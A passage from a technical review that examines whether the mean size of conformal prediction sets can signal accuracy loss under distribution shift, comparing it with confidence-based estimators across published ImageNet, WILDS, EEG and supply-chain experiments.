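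How much it must rise depends on accuracy. Any set that contains the true label when the top guess is wrong also contains that wrong top guess, because the top label always enters first. The share of such sets is at least coverage minus accuracy. Adding this to the identity from earlier gives

mean set size ≥ 2 × coverage − accuracy.

If recalibration holds coverage at 0.90, the minimum mean set size is 1.80 minus accuracy, so it rises by 0.01 labels for each percentage point of accuracy lost. On ImageNet-R, where ViT-B's accuracy is 56.8%, recalibrated sets would need to average at least 1.23 labels, while the THR sets with a frozen threshold averaged 0.95. With a frozen threshold, the minimum can fall as accuracy falls, because coverage falls too.

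This undermines one kind of evidence for using set size as an alarm. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested six language models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and report "a clear negative correlation between model performance and prediction set size" at the same coverage. They take this as support for using set size to measure a model's uncertainty.

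Yang and Liu's finding is plausible, though they give no coefficient. But they calibrated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, so there was no shift and coverage stayed near its target for every model. Under those conditions, less accurate models need larger sets. They did not test how one model's sets change when its threshold stays fixed and its accuracy falls, which is the case that matters for an alarm.

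Some methods reset the threshold continuously. In the basic version, which Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, take as their starting point, the true label arrives after every prediction, and then

next threshold = current threshold + η × (miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and each hit lowers it by 0.005, so it settles when one set in ten misses. For any sequence of data, the average miss rate over T predictions differs from α by at most (D + η)/(ηT), where D is the largest value the threshold ever needs to take. With D = 1 and T = 1,000, that is 2.1 points.

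Coverage alone puts little constraint on set size. Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that an algorithm could reach 90% coverage by returning the full list of labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. On ImageNet, this algorithm would average 900 labels per set, however easy or hard the photographs were.

More sensible algorithms also give widely different results. Kasa and colleagues ran five online methods on the stream of ImageNet-C photographs in which the severity of corruption gradually rises and falls. SAOCP, Bhatnagar and colleagues' method, combines many copies of an update like the one above, each active for a limited stretch of the data. The last column gives the largest mean set size over any 128 consecutive photographs.

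| Method | Coverage | Mean set size | Largest local mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold | 0.59 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| FACI | 0.90 | 101 | 455 |
| MAGL | 0.90 | 117 | 573 |
| SAOCP | 0.79 | 145 | 353 |
| MAGL-D | 0.90 | 403 | 856 |
| MAGDIS | 0.90 | 417 | 841 |

Four of the methods reached the same coverage on the same stream, but their mean set sizes range from 101 to 417. Even when the methods receive true labels, set size depends strongly on the update rule, so a mean size of 400 in one system may reflect the same conditions as a mean size of 100 in another. A team that receives every true label can compute accuracy directly.

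A few labels can also make set size more informative. Zhou and colleagues split a small labelled sample from the new data, using one part to train an "audit" model that predicts whether the original model's guess is right and the other to calibrate the sets. With two classes, the audit model's estimate replaces the original model's probability for its predicted class. If the original model gives a transaction a 0.97 probability of being legitimate but the audit model estimates that such guesses are right 70% of the time, the probabilities become 0.70 and 0.30, and the set can include both labels. Set size then reflects errors on the new data that can't be detected from the original model's scores alone.

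### Entropy-scaled sets

Kasa and colleagues call their entropy scaling, which enlarges sets without any labels, ECP (entropy scaled conformal prediction). If u is the 90th percentile of entropy across the test photographs, a label enters the set when

p(y) × max(1, u) ≥ τ.

A stronger version uses u² instead of u. Both are equivalent to dividing the cutoff by the scaling factor, so with τ = 0.15 and u = 2, the cutoff falls to 0.075 under linear scaling and 0.0375 under quadratic scaling. Taking the maximum with 1 keeps the scaling factor from falling below 1, so the sets are never smaller than the ordinary ones.

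The sets grow considerably. Each cell gives the mean set size, with coverage in brackets.

| Test data | ResNet-50, frozen | ResNet-50, linear | ResNet-50, quadratic | ViT-B, frozen | ViT-B, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.5 (0.81) | 4.2 (0.86) | 7.6 (0.91) | 1.2 (0.80) | 2.4 (0.90) |
| ImageNet-R | 3.4 (0.50) | 9.1 (0.61) | 23.3 (0.72) | 0.9 (0.58) | 8.3 (0.78) |
| ImageNet-A | 3.4 (0.03) | 7.4 (0.10) | 15.1 (0.27) | 1.2 (0.47) | 6.5 (0.76) |

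ViT-B's sets, which stayed almost the same size with a frozen threshold, now grow on the harder datasets. Coverage rises everywhere but is still well below 90% on the two hard shifts. On FMOW, a satellite image dataset, quadratic scaling raises coverage from 87% to 96%, overshooting the target. The right factor would be τ divided by the cutoff that gives 90% coverage on the new data, but finding that cutoff requires labels. Kasa and colleagues used labels to check, and found that a power of u between 1 and 2 fitted mild and moderate shifts, while ImageNet-R needed a higher power.

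A second method, EACP, first adapts the model to the new data with ETA, an entropy-minimising procedure, and then applies the same scaling. Lower entropy gives a smaller scaling factor, which can shrink the sets. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R with quadratic scaling, the mean set size fell from 23.3 labels to 16.1 and coverage rose from 0.72 to 0.80. On the RXRX1 cell images, however, the sets grew from 137 labels to 177.

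Kasa and colleagues found that larger EACP sets consistently went with lower coverage, which they regard as important for users. This is circular as evidence about set size, because EACP's cutoff is τ divided by a function of entropy, so batches with higher entropy get larger sets by construction.

In a batch with u = 2 and quadratic scaling, even the clear squirrel photograph, with probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, gets a set of two labels, only because the other photographs in the batch are harder. A team that wants this signal can monitor u directly, without computing prediction sets.

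The sets also grow too little when a model is confidently wrong, because its entropy stays low. With quadratic scaling, ResNet-50's sets are smaller on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R, averaging 15.1 labels compared with 23.3. Yet in Kasa and Taylor's tests, the same architecture classified almost none of the ImageNet-A images correctly, compared with 36% of those in ImageNet-R.

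## How covariate, corruption and subpopulation shift differ

Even with the same score, coverage target and frozen threshold, a rise of 0.3 labels in average set size can accompany a large accuracy loss under one shift and no loss under another. The accuracy loss depends on which inputs the shift adds and whether the model loses confidence on them.

### Covariate shift

When only the mix of inputs changes, average set size can track accuracy perfectly. Suppose a model classifies photographs from an easy group with 95% accuracy and a mean set size of 1.1, and from a hard group with 70% accuracy and a mean set size of 2.0. The source data are 80% easy and 20% hard.

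| Data | Accuracy | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|
| Source: 80% easy, 20% hard | 90% | 1.28 |
| 40% easy, 60% hard | 80% | 1.64 |
| 80% source mix, 20% unfamiliar group | 82% | 1.22 |

When the hard group's share of the data rises from 20% to 60%, accuracy falls by 10 points and the mean set size rises by 0.36 labels. Accuracy changes linearly with mean set size across all mixes of the two groups, so a team that knew both figures for each group could calculate accuracy from the mean set size.

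The last row replaces a fifth of the original photographs with a group that the source data did not include, such as pictures from a new infrared camera. The model gives each new image a single confident label, and half of those labels are wrong. Accuracy falls by 8 points to 82% while the sets shrink slightly, so a team using the straight line would estimate an accuracy of almost 92%.

A formula from Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, extends the calculation to any number of groups. Let w(x) be the density ratio, meaning how many times more common an input x is in deployment than in the source data. Let s(x) be the coverage on inputs like x minus the target coverage. If coverage on the source data meets its target exactly, then

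deployment coverage − target coverage = Cov(w, s),

where the covariance is over the source data. Coverage falls when the inputs that become more common are the ones that the sets covered poorly. Suppose the target in the example is 95%, with 97% coverage on the easy group and 87% on the hard one. Moving to the 40/60 mix makes w equal to 0.5 for easy photographs and 3 for hard ones. The covariance is −0.04, so coverage drops to 91%.

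The same derivation works for anything that depends only on the input. If a(x) is the model's accuracy on inputs like x, then

change in mean set size = Cov(w, set size)

change in accuracy = Cov(w, a).

Under covariate shift, set size tracks accuracy if the inputs that become more common have larger sets and lower accuracy than the rest. A team can check part of this before deployment by dividing its labelled source data into groups, such as hospitals or camera types, and testing whether the groups with larger sets have lower accuracy. The check doesn't cover inputs missing from the source data. The formula assumes that every deployment input could also have appeared in the source data, which is not true of the infrared photographs.

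### Patients and brain recordings

Chatterjee and colleagues tested conformal sets on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity and vary between patients and recording conditions. The two tasks were to label short segments as normal or abnormal and to sort segments into six types, including eye movements and several patterns linked to epilepsy. The team trained a convolutional network from scratch and used 15% of each dataset for calibration and another 15% for testing.

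The ordinary threshold gave too little coverage. Reweighting the calibration scores by an estimate of the density ratio w(x) did not improve coverage significantly, although the correct w(x) would restore the guarantee under covariate shift. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that EEG shifts are more complex than covariate shift. They also say that w(x) is hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and that problem alone could explain the result.

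Neighbourhood conformal prediction worked better. It sets a separate threshold for each new segment, using the calibration segments that the network treats as most similar to it. At an 80% target, it gave 25% more coverage than the ordinary threshold with only a modest increase in set size. At stricter targets, it gave higher coverage with smaller sets. Mean set size was therefore a poor guide to how often the sets contained the true label. However, this compares two methods on the same recordings, whereas a monitoring team would compare one method before and after a shift. The paper gives set sizes only in a chart and reports no accuracies.

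It is also unclear how much shift the test contained. The team split each dataset "globally" and does not say whether segments from one patient could appear in both the calibration and test sets. A random split by segment would make the two sets exchangeable, and with 17,003 calibration segments in the six-type task, coverage would normally be within one percentage point of its target. The shortfall suggests that the split separated patients, or that something other than patient differences caused the low coverage.

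### Corruption by severity

For four ImageNet-C corruptions, Kasa and colleagues report coverage at each severity, with a THR threshold frozen at a 90% target.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Motion blur | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Contrast | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

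Coverage falls at every severity step in every row, but the same severity level does different amounts of damage across corruptions. The strongest brightness change lowers coverage less than severity 2 of motion blur or noise. Losses are also uneven within a row: under contrast, coverage falls 17 points between severities 1 and 3 and another 57 between 3 and 5. A useful monitor would have to respond early in that range and keep responding. In the SimCLRv2 experiments, mean THR set size instead rose slightly, then fell sharply as the sets emptied.

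This table has no set sizes, but *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reports both size and coverage for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. It compares APS with the paper's own method, which is meant to produce larger sets on unfamiliar inputs.

Bernoulli prediction sets (BPS) start from an ensemble of 12 networks. Disagreement between the networks is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which is due to the model's lack of knowledge. APS uses the average of the 12 predictions, which can hide the disagreement. BPS looks for the smallest set that reaches the required probability under all 12. Suppose the requirement is 0.90, and for one photograph 11 networks give frog a probability of 1 while the twelfth gives deer a probability of 1. The average gives frog a probability of 0.92, so the APS set needs only the frog. BPS has to include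 each animal with a probability of at least 0.90, so its smallest expected size is 1.8.

Both methods in the table below use standard conformal calibration on clean photographs with a 90% coverage target. Each cell gives the mean set size, with coverage in brackets.

| Test data | APS | BPS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 1.01 (0.90) | 1.09 (0.90) |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 1.31 (0.84) | 1.62 (0.87) |
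| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 1.56 (0.51) | 2.08 (0.60) |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 1.53 (0.38) | 2.10 (0.48) |

APS and BPS sets both grow at first, and BPS sets grow more, as intended. At severity 1, the mean BPS size is already 49% above its clean value, compared with 30% for APS, so modelling epistemic uncertainty gives a stronger early signal here. But BPS sizes still plateau. From severity 3 to severity 5, APS loses 13 points of coverage and BPS loses 12, while their mean sizes change by −0.03 and +0.02, because both replace correct labels with wrong ones at almost the same rate.

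The plateau also remains under a stricter coverage requirement. Javanmardi and colleagues calibrated BPS so that sets would reach 90% coverage on at least 90% of individual photographs, as judged by labels from many human annotators. The mean size was then 1.45 on clean photographs and 2.59, 3.52 and 3.57 at the three severities. Coverage was 0.98 on clean photographs and still 0.96 at severity 1, then fell to 0.77 and 0.67. The early rise in size would be a good warning because it comes before most of the coverage loss. But size barely changed between the two highest severities, so a team could not use it to see whether conditions were still getting worse. These experiments cover one type of noise on one small dataset, and the tables do not include accuracy.

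### Subpopulation shift

When known groups change in proportion, average results again depend on the mix of easy and hard examples. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) built 26 groups of three ImageNet classes each, then drew 100 test mixes with very uneven proportions. They calibrated a vision transformer with THR at a 95% target and averaged each result over 15 calibration splits. Ordinary conformal sets had too little coverage in some mixes and too much in others, because a mix can contain more of the hard groups or more of the easy ones. Calibrating for the hardest group kept coverage above the target in every mix, but by far too much.

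Wang and colleagues adjust the threshold by training a second classifier to estimate which group each input belongs to, then weighting the calibration data to match. A monitoring team could use the same classifier to estimate accuracy without set sizes. If it estimates that 60% of the new photographs come from the hard group in the earlier example, weighting each group's source accuracy by its share gives an estimated accuracy of 80%.

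Such a classifier can't handle a group it has never seen. Wang and colleagues built their groups with BREEDS, which makes subpopulation benchmarks from ImageNet's class hierarchy, but every group in their tests also appeared in the calibration data. The closest tests of new subgroups of known classes in these papers use datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from real applications. Kasa and colleagues calibrated on photographs from familiar conditions, set the THR threshold for 90% target coverage, and then kept it fixed.

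| Dataset | What is new in the test data | Number of classes | Coverage | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals) | Camera traps in other places | 182 | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| RXRX1 (cells) | Later laboratory batches | 1,139 | 0.84 | 81.8 |
| FMOW (satellite images) | Later years | 62 | 0.87 | 6.2 |

Coverage on familiar data should be close to 0.90, so these shifts lowered it by about 6, 6 and 3 percentage points. The paper does not give mean set sizes on familiar data, so we can't tell whether the sets grew. It also does not give accuracy. Set sizes can't be compared across datasets either, since RXRX1 sets are 21 times as large as iWildCam sets at the same coverage.

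Mean set size can change even between repeat runs. A second table in the same paper lists the frozen iWildCam sets at 3.5 labels with 0.83 coverage. That differs from the first table by 0.4 labels at nearly the same coverage, so a change in the set-up could trigger an alarm for a 10% rise.

Kasa and colleagues also built uncalibrated sets by adding labels until their total probability reached 0.90. If the probabilities were accurate, these sets would contain the true label at least 90% of the time. They contained it 83% of the time on FMOW, 76% on iWildCam and only 48% on RXRX1, where the sets averaged 6.4 labels. The RXRX1 model is severely overconfident on the new batches. The frozen threshold still gave 84% coverage there, probably because the model was already overconfident on familiar batches and calibration had compensated by setting a very low cutoff.

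### Supply-chain models during COVID-19

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight classifiers that predict details of business orders, such as payment terms or the plant that will supply an item. The classifiers are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020, calibrated APS at a 90% coverage target on records from the first months of the pandemic, and tested them on records from after July 2020. The coverage figures are averages over 50 training runs, and the entropy changes come from a separate experiment with ten runs.

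| What the model predicts | Classes | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | −1.98 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | −1.27 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | +0.47 |
| Delivery terms, by item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | not reported |
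| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | +0.18 |
| Delivery terms, by order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | +0.36 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.03 |

Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 points over the same months. In the three worst cases, entropy also fell, so the models became more certain while their sets contained the right answer less often. For payment terms, entropy fell by 1.98, about the same as going from seven equally likely labels to complete certainty. A team watching only for rises in entropy would have missed all three failures, but one that also flagged unusual falls would have caught them, because each fall was larger than any of the rises.

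Lee says that the sets shrank in these three tasks, which is likely, because more concentrated probabilities usually give smaller APS sets. But Lee's evidence is that the true labels' nonconformity scores rose. This shows only that the true labels dropped out of the sets, not that the sets shrank, because a set can lose its true label and gain several wrong ones.

Lee traces the failures to models that depend heavily on one feature. In the three worst tasks, a single feature accounted for 47% to 54% of total feature importance. For shipping condition and sales group, that feature was a document number, and the training and test records had only about 2% of its values in common. A tree that splits on document numbers will probably send all the new, higher numbers down the same branch and so give them similar predictions, even when the orders are very different. As in the infrared camera example,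 the model is confident about inputs that the source data never included.

Testing the inputs for shift would not have picked out the failures either. Three standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, including the sales office model, whose coverage barely changed. The correlation between the size of the detected shift and the drop in coverage was at most 0.19. The importance of the top feature tracked the drop in coverage much better, with a rank correlation of 0.853 across 16 tasks (the eight above and eight from other fields). Lee found much weaker correlations for random forests and neural networks, so feature importance may only be a useful warning sign for boosted trees.

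Changing the score to RAPS shrank the sales group model's coverage drop from 73.5 points to 10.4 in a comparison over ten runs, but the model's prediction sets averaged 232 of the 459 possible labels. RAPS made the coverage drop for shipping condition slightly worse.

### Sets that grow while accuracy holds

A shift can also enlarge the sets without lowering accuracy. Suppose a new group replaces a fifth of the original mix of easy and hard photographs, and the model is right on 90% of this group but has a mean set size of 2.4. Overall accuracy stays at 90%, while the mean set size rises from 1.28 to 1.50. A straight line relating accuracy to mean set size, drawn through the two original groups, would predict an accuracy of about 84% at 1.50.

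This can happen when a change in the inputs shrinks all of the model's logits by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the temperature without recalibrating. Dim lighting might do roughly this to some models.

None of the experiments described so far shows a shift that enlarged the sets and left accuracy unchanged. The two closest results do not include accuracy, and the second measures entropy rather than set size. With light Gaussian noise, BPS sets grew by 49% while coverage fell by only 3 points. For Lee's shipping point model, entropy rose more than in any other task, yet the median run lost only 1.2 points of coverage. The average loss was 18.5 points, mostly because of a few bad runs.

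The lack of cases may be because researchers usually build distribution shift benchmarks from shifts that make models fail. Experiments on these benchmarks therefore give little idea of how many false alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary use, where harmless changes in lighting, software or customers may be common.

A team can easily check a false alarm by labeling 200 inputs from the flagged batch. If accuracy is 90%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, which is enough to rule out a fall to 80%. But if accuracy falls while the sets stay small, the team gets no signal to label a sample.

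### Concept change

Concept change can lower accuracy by any amount without changing any prediction set, because the sets depend only on the inputs and the model. If the input distribution stays the same, so do the distributions of set size, entropy and top probability.

Suppose a fraud model classifies 950 of 1,000 transactions correctly. The transactions include 200 payments to a certain kind of reseller, and the model classifies all 200 as legitimate, correctly in 195 cases. The bank then decides to count every such payment as fraud. The model is now wrong on all 200, and its accuracy on the same 1,000 transactions falls from 95% to 75.5%, while the mean set size stays the same.

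The same argument applies to every method that uses only labelled source data, the model and unlabelled new inputs. Two deployments could have the same new inputs, yet the model could be 90% accurate in one, where the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, and 40% accurate in the other, where that relation has changed. The method receives identical data in both, so it must return the same accuracy estimate, which is wrong by at least 25 points in at least one of them. Garg and colleagues, who proposed ATC, state more generally that identifying a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for that data. Any method that works therefore relies on assumptions about the shift, whether or not its designers state them.

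Covariate shift is one such assumption. If the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, and every new input could also have appeared in the source data, a team with enough source labels can estimate the model's accuracy on each kind of input and average over the new mix. Set size can then work as a simpler substitute for that calculation, as it did when the hard group grew.

If the new inputs lie outside the source data, source labels aren't enough to estimate the model's accuracy on them, even when the relation between inputs and labels is fixed. In the infrared example, the model was right on half of the new photographs, and its overall accuracy was 82%. If it had been right on 95% of them, overall accuracy would have been 91%, with the same prediction sets and the same mean size of 1.22. Labelling 50 of the infrared photographs would distinguish the two cases, because the model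 would be right on about 25 in the first and about 47 in the second.

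## Whether set size predicts accuracy loss better than plain confidence

Average confidence is the mean probability of the top label over a batch. It comes from the same model output as mean set size but needs no threshold or calibration data. So a team that can see the probabilities gains from monitoring set size only if set size tracks accuracy more closely than average confidence does.

### Set size and accuracy on eight datasets

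Kasa and Taylor's tables allow a rough test of set size by itself. Take the source data and the seven shifted datasets in their main results, rank all eight by accuracy and by mean THR set size, and compare the two orders. The Spearman rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a dataset's two ranks and n is the number of datasets. An alarm for growing sets needs ρ to be close to −1, so that the least accurate datasets have the largest sets. In the table, rank 1 is the highest accuracy or the largest mean size, and tied datasets share the average of their ranks.

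| Test data | ResNet-50: accuracy rank | Size rank | d² | ViT-B: accuracy rank | Size rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 1 | 8 | 49 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 2 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet-R | 5 | 1 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
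| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 7 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| ImageNet-A | 8 | 3 | 25 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| *Sum* | | | 136 | | | 41 |

With n = 8, the denominator is 504. The correlation is 1 − 816/504 = −0.62 for ResNet-50, which is the sign an alarm needs, and 1 − 246/504 = +0.51 for ViT-B, which is the wrong one. (The earlier table of rank correlations used accuracy loss, so its signs are reversed. It also left out the source data and included ImageNet-W.)

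With only eight datasets, we can't rule out a true correlation of zero for either model. The rough 95% interval is −0.92 to +0.15 for ResNet-50 and −0.31 to +0.89 for ViT-B. Detecting a true correlation of 0.62 with 80% power would take about 18 independent datasets, and these eight are not independent because four of them are the source validation photographs with a corruption added, averaged over five severities.

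ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are also hard to compare with the rest because they cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Without them, the correlations are −0.77 for ResNet-50 and +0.79 for ViT-B. The two models then differ more, but neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which requires a magnitude of about 0.89 with six datasets.

A linear fit of accuracy to mean set size across all eight datasets explains about 60% of the variance in accuracy for ResNet-50 and 12% for ViT-B. Kasa and Taylor do not report average confidence, so the same calculation for confidence needs data from other experiments.

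### How well confidence predicts accuracy

Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. If a model is 85% accurate on source data and its average confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.80 in deployment, DoC estimates 77%. This corrects for a constant amount of overconfidence but not for overconfidence that grows under the shift. ATC, which estimates accuracy as the share of inputs above a confidence cutoff, usually does better.

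Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, measured both on a wide range of shifts, with 259 pre-trained models for ImageNet and 18 or 30 models for each of the other tasks. They also tested a correction for unfamiliar inputs, which measures the average distance between the model's internal representation of each new input and those of the 25 nearest training examples. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile on source validation data, the method counts the prediction as wrong, whatever its confidence. A refined version sets a separate distance limit for each class.

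The table gives the mean absolute error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points, for a selection of their tasks.

| Shift | DoC | ATC | ATC with distance check | ATC with class-wise distance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C | 2.73 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 4.94 | 1.90 | 1.43 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | 19.26 | 6.05 | 4.75 | 3.28 |
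| ImageNet to ImageNet-A | 38.66 | 26.81 | 23.20 | 17.95 |
| Living-17 (new animal breeds) | 21.08 | 17.98 | 15.86 | 14.45 |
| FMOW (satellite images) | 3.54 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 1.91 |
| RXRX1 (cells) | 7.47 | 6.02 | 5.01 | 3.86 |
| iWildCam (animals) | 8.14 | 7.15 | 7.92 | 9.13 |
| MNIST to SVHN (digits) | 61.41 | 49.52 | 17.41 | 15.96 |

On mild shifts, ATC estimates accuracy to within a few points, which nobody has shown set size can do. On ImageNet-A and Living-17 its estimates are off by 18 points or more, and on the digit datasets they are nearly useless. Models make many confident errors on these shifts, so set size would probably fail there too.

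The distance check helps because the representation contains information that the probabilities don't. In the infrared camera example from the last section, a fifth of the photographs are infrared and the model gives each of them one confident label. Suppose an estimator measures accuracy correctly on the familiar photographs. If it counts every infrared photograph as correct, it reports 92%. If it uses a distance check that rejects them all and counts them as wrong, it reports 72%. The true accuracy is 82%, so both estimates are off by 10 points, but only the second would trigger an alarm.

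Roschewitz and Glocker accept this pessimism because they consider it safer than optimism. They attribute the worse result on iWildCam to validation data that lacked some classes and so gave a poor distance limit.

A single cutoff for all classes causes another kind of error, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, fitted a separate cutoff for each predicted class and tested this on 197 shifts. Of these, 190 were corruptions of two CIFAR datasets whose training data they had made unbalanced, and seven were skin lesion collections from other institutions. Mean error fell from 4.38 to 3.50 points for ATC and from 4.45 to 2.93 for ATC with temperature scaling. DoC improved less, from 10.40 to 9.76.

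Confidence can also predict accuracy poorly for one architecture while working for others. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 12 label-free measures by R², the share of the variance in accuracy that a fitted line explains across many shifted datasets. The table shows results for three of the measures on the 95 ImageNet-C datasets.

| Model | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm |
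|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.967 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.989 |

The ViT-B row is the closest match to Kasa and Taylor's ViT-B, for which set size explained 12% of the variance and the slope had the wrong sign. The comparison is loose because the weights may differ, and because Deng and colleagues used far more datasets, all of them corruptions, and a transformed accuracy scale. Still, the gap between 0.12 and 0.97 is large enough that average confidence looks like the better monitor for this model. The ConvNeXt result counts against average confidence, though average confidence reached 0.969 for the same network on a different set of corruptions that simulate depth and camera motion.

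A high R² also does not give a team an accuracy estimate. Fitting the line requires accuracy measured on labeled shifted data, while DoC and ATC need only source labels.

The nuclear norm did best in this benchmark because it uses more than the confidence of each prediction. It is the sum of the singular values of the table of probabilities, which has one row per input and one column per class. The singular values measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. Suppose a ten-class model labels 100 photographs with complete certainty. If its labels are spread evenly over the classes, the nuclear norm (scaled to a maximum of 1) is 1. If it labels every photograph "frog", the value is 0.32. Average confidence and mean THR set size are 1 in both cases. However, the low value is misleading if most of the photographs really are of frogs. In tests with unbalanced classes, the nuclear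 norm became unreliable when the imbalance was severe, while average confidence remained reliable.

### The comparison nobody seems to have published

No published experiment seems to test mean set size against average confidence as a predictor of accuracy under shift. Deng and colleagues' 12 measures do not include set size. Li and colleagues set conformal prediction aside because prediction sets "do not directly reflect the underlying model's performance". *ODD* (2025), which estimates accuracy from the overlap between source and new data, uses as baselines average confidence, DoC, ATC and a method based on optimal transport. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) fuses the predictions of two models, then sets a cutoff on source data as ATC does. Chau and colleagues compared set size with confidence directly, but only on individual inputs.

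Lu and colleagues ran the closest test on whole datasets. Their conformal estimate averages the probabilities inside each THR set. They trained a network five times on each task and measured the error of several estimates on seven shifts, four of which came from the same collection of mammograms. The figures below are averages over the seven shifts, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Raw probabilities | After temperature scaling |
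|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 23.5 | 9.8 |
| DoC | 21.6 | 6.4 |
| ATC | 26.5 | 5.0 |
| Conformal, target coverage set to source accuracy | 21.5 | 10.6 |
| Conformal, target coverage set to average confidence on new data | 16.2 | 9.7 |

With raw probabilities, one of the two conformal estimates had the lowest error on five of the seven shifts. After temperature scaling, which needs only source labels and the logits, a conformal estimate had the lowest error on one shift, and ATC's average error was half that of the conformal estimates. The conformal approach may therefore suit a team that buys a closed product and can't rescale its outputs.

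The first conformal version often stays close to average confidence, as the two-class derivation predicts. With raw probabilities, the two differed by at most one point on five of the seven shifts.

Two details make the table less certain. The published results give both conformal versions the same name on most datasets, so this table tells them apart based on the one dataset where the names differ. The printed formula for DoC adds the size of the change in confidence to the source accuracy, so it could never predict a drop in accuracy, and its error would always be at least as large as the actual drop. After temperature scaling, five of the seven reported errors are smaller than the actual drop, so the code presumably doesn't use this formula.

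None of this tests set size by itself, because the estimate depends on both the number of labels in each set and their probabilities.

In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) instead use confidence to repair the sets. Suppose α is 0.10 and a tenth of the new photographs have a top probability below 0.30. If only 4% of source photographs do, the model has become less confident, and the method recalibrates on the source data with an error rate of 4% instead of 10%. This loosens the threshold and enlarges the sets. The full method makes a second estimate from the high-confidence end and uses the smaller of the two error rates.

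On ImageNet-Sketch, a frozen THR threshold with a 90% target gave only 38% coverage. Recalibration closed most of the coverage gap for THR on several natural shifts. The method partly failed on a network trained with domain adaptation, because the network's top probabilities were close to 1 on almost every input and gave one of the two estimates no useful information.

Repaired sets might make a better monitor than frozen ones. When coverage stays at 90%, mean set size can't fall below 1.80 minus accuracy, as the section on thresholds showed, so a large enough accuracy loss must enlarge the sets. But here the extra signal comes from the top probabilities, which the team could monitor directly. Yilmaz and Heckel did not test this, and they describe estimating accuracy as a fundamentally different problem from recalibration.

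### How many inputs an alarm needs

Even when set size moves in the right direction, the change may be too small to see. On ImageNet-V2, ViT-B's accuracy falls by 10.6 points while its mean THR set size rises from 1.19 to 1.22. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of inputs needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of set size and Δ is the change in the mean. Kasa and Taylor don't report σ, but 0.5 is plausible for sets that mostly hold one label. Then n = (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.03)², or about 2,200 inputs.

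The published means have two decimals, so the real change could be between 0.02 and 0.04, which puts n between about 1,200 and 4,900. If σ were 1.0, the central estimate of n would rise to about 8,700. The calculation also treats the source mean as known exactly. This is reasonable with 25,000 source photographs but not with 1,000, where the error in the mean would be about half the size of the change.

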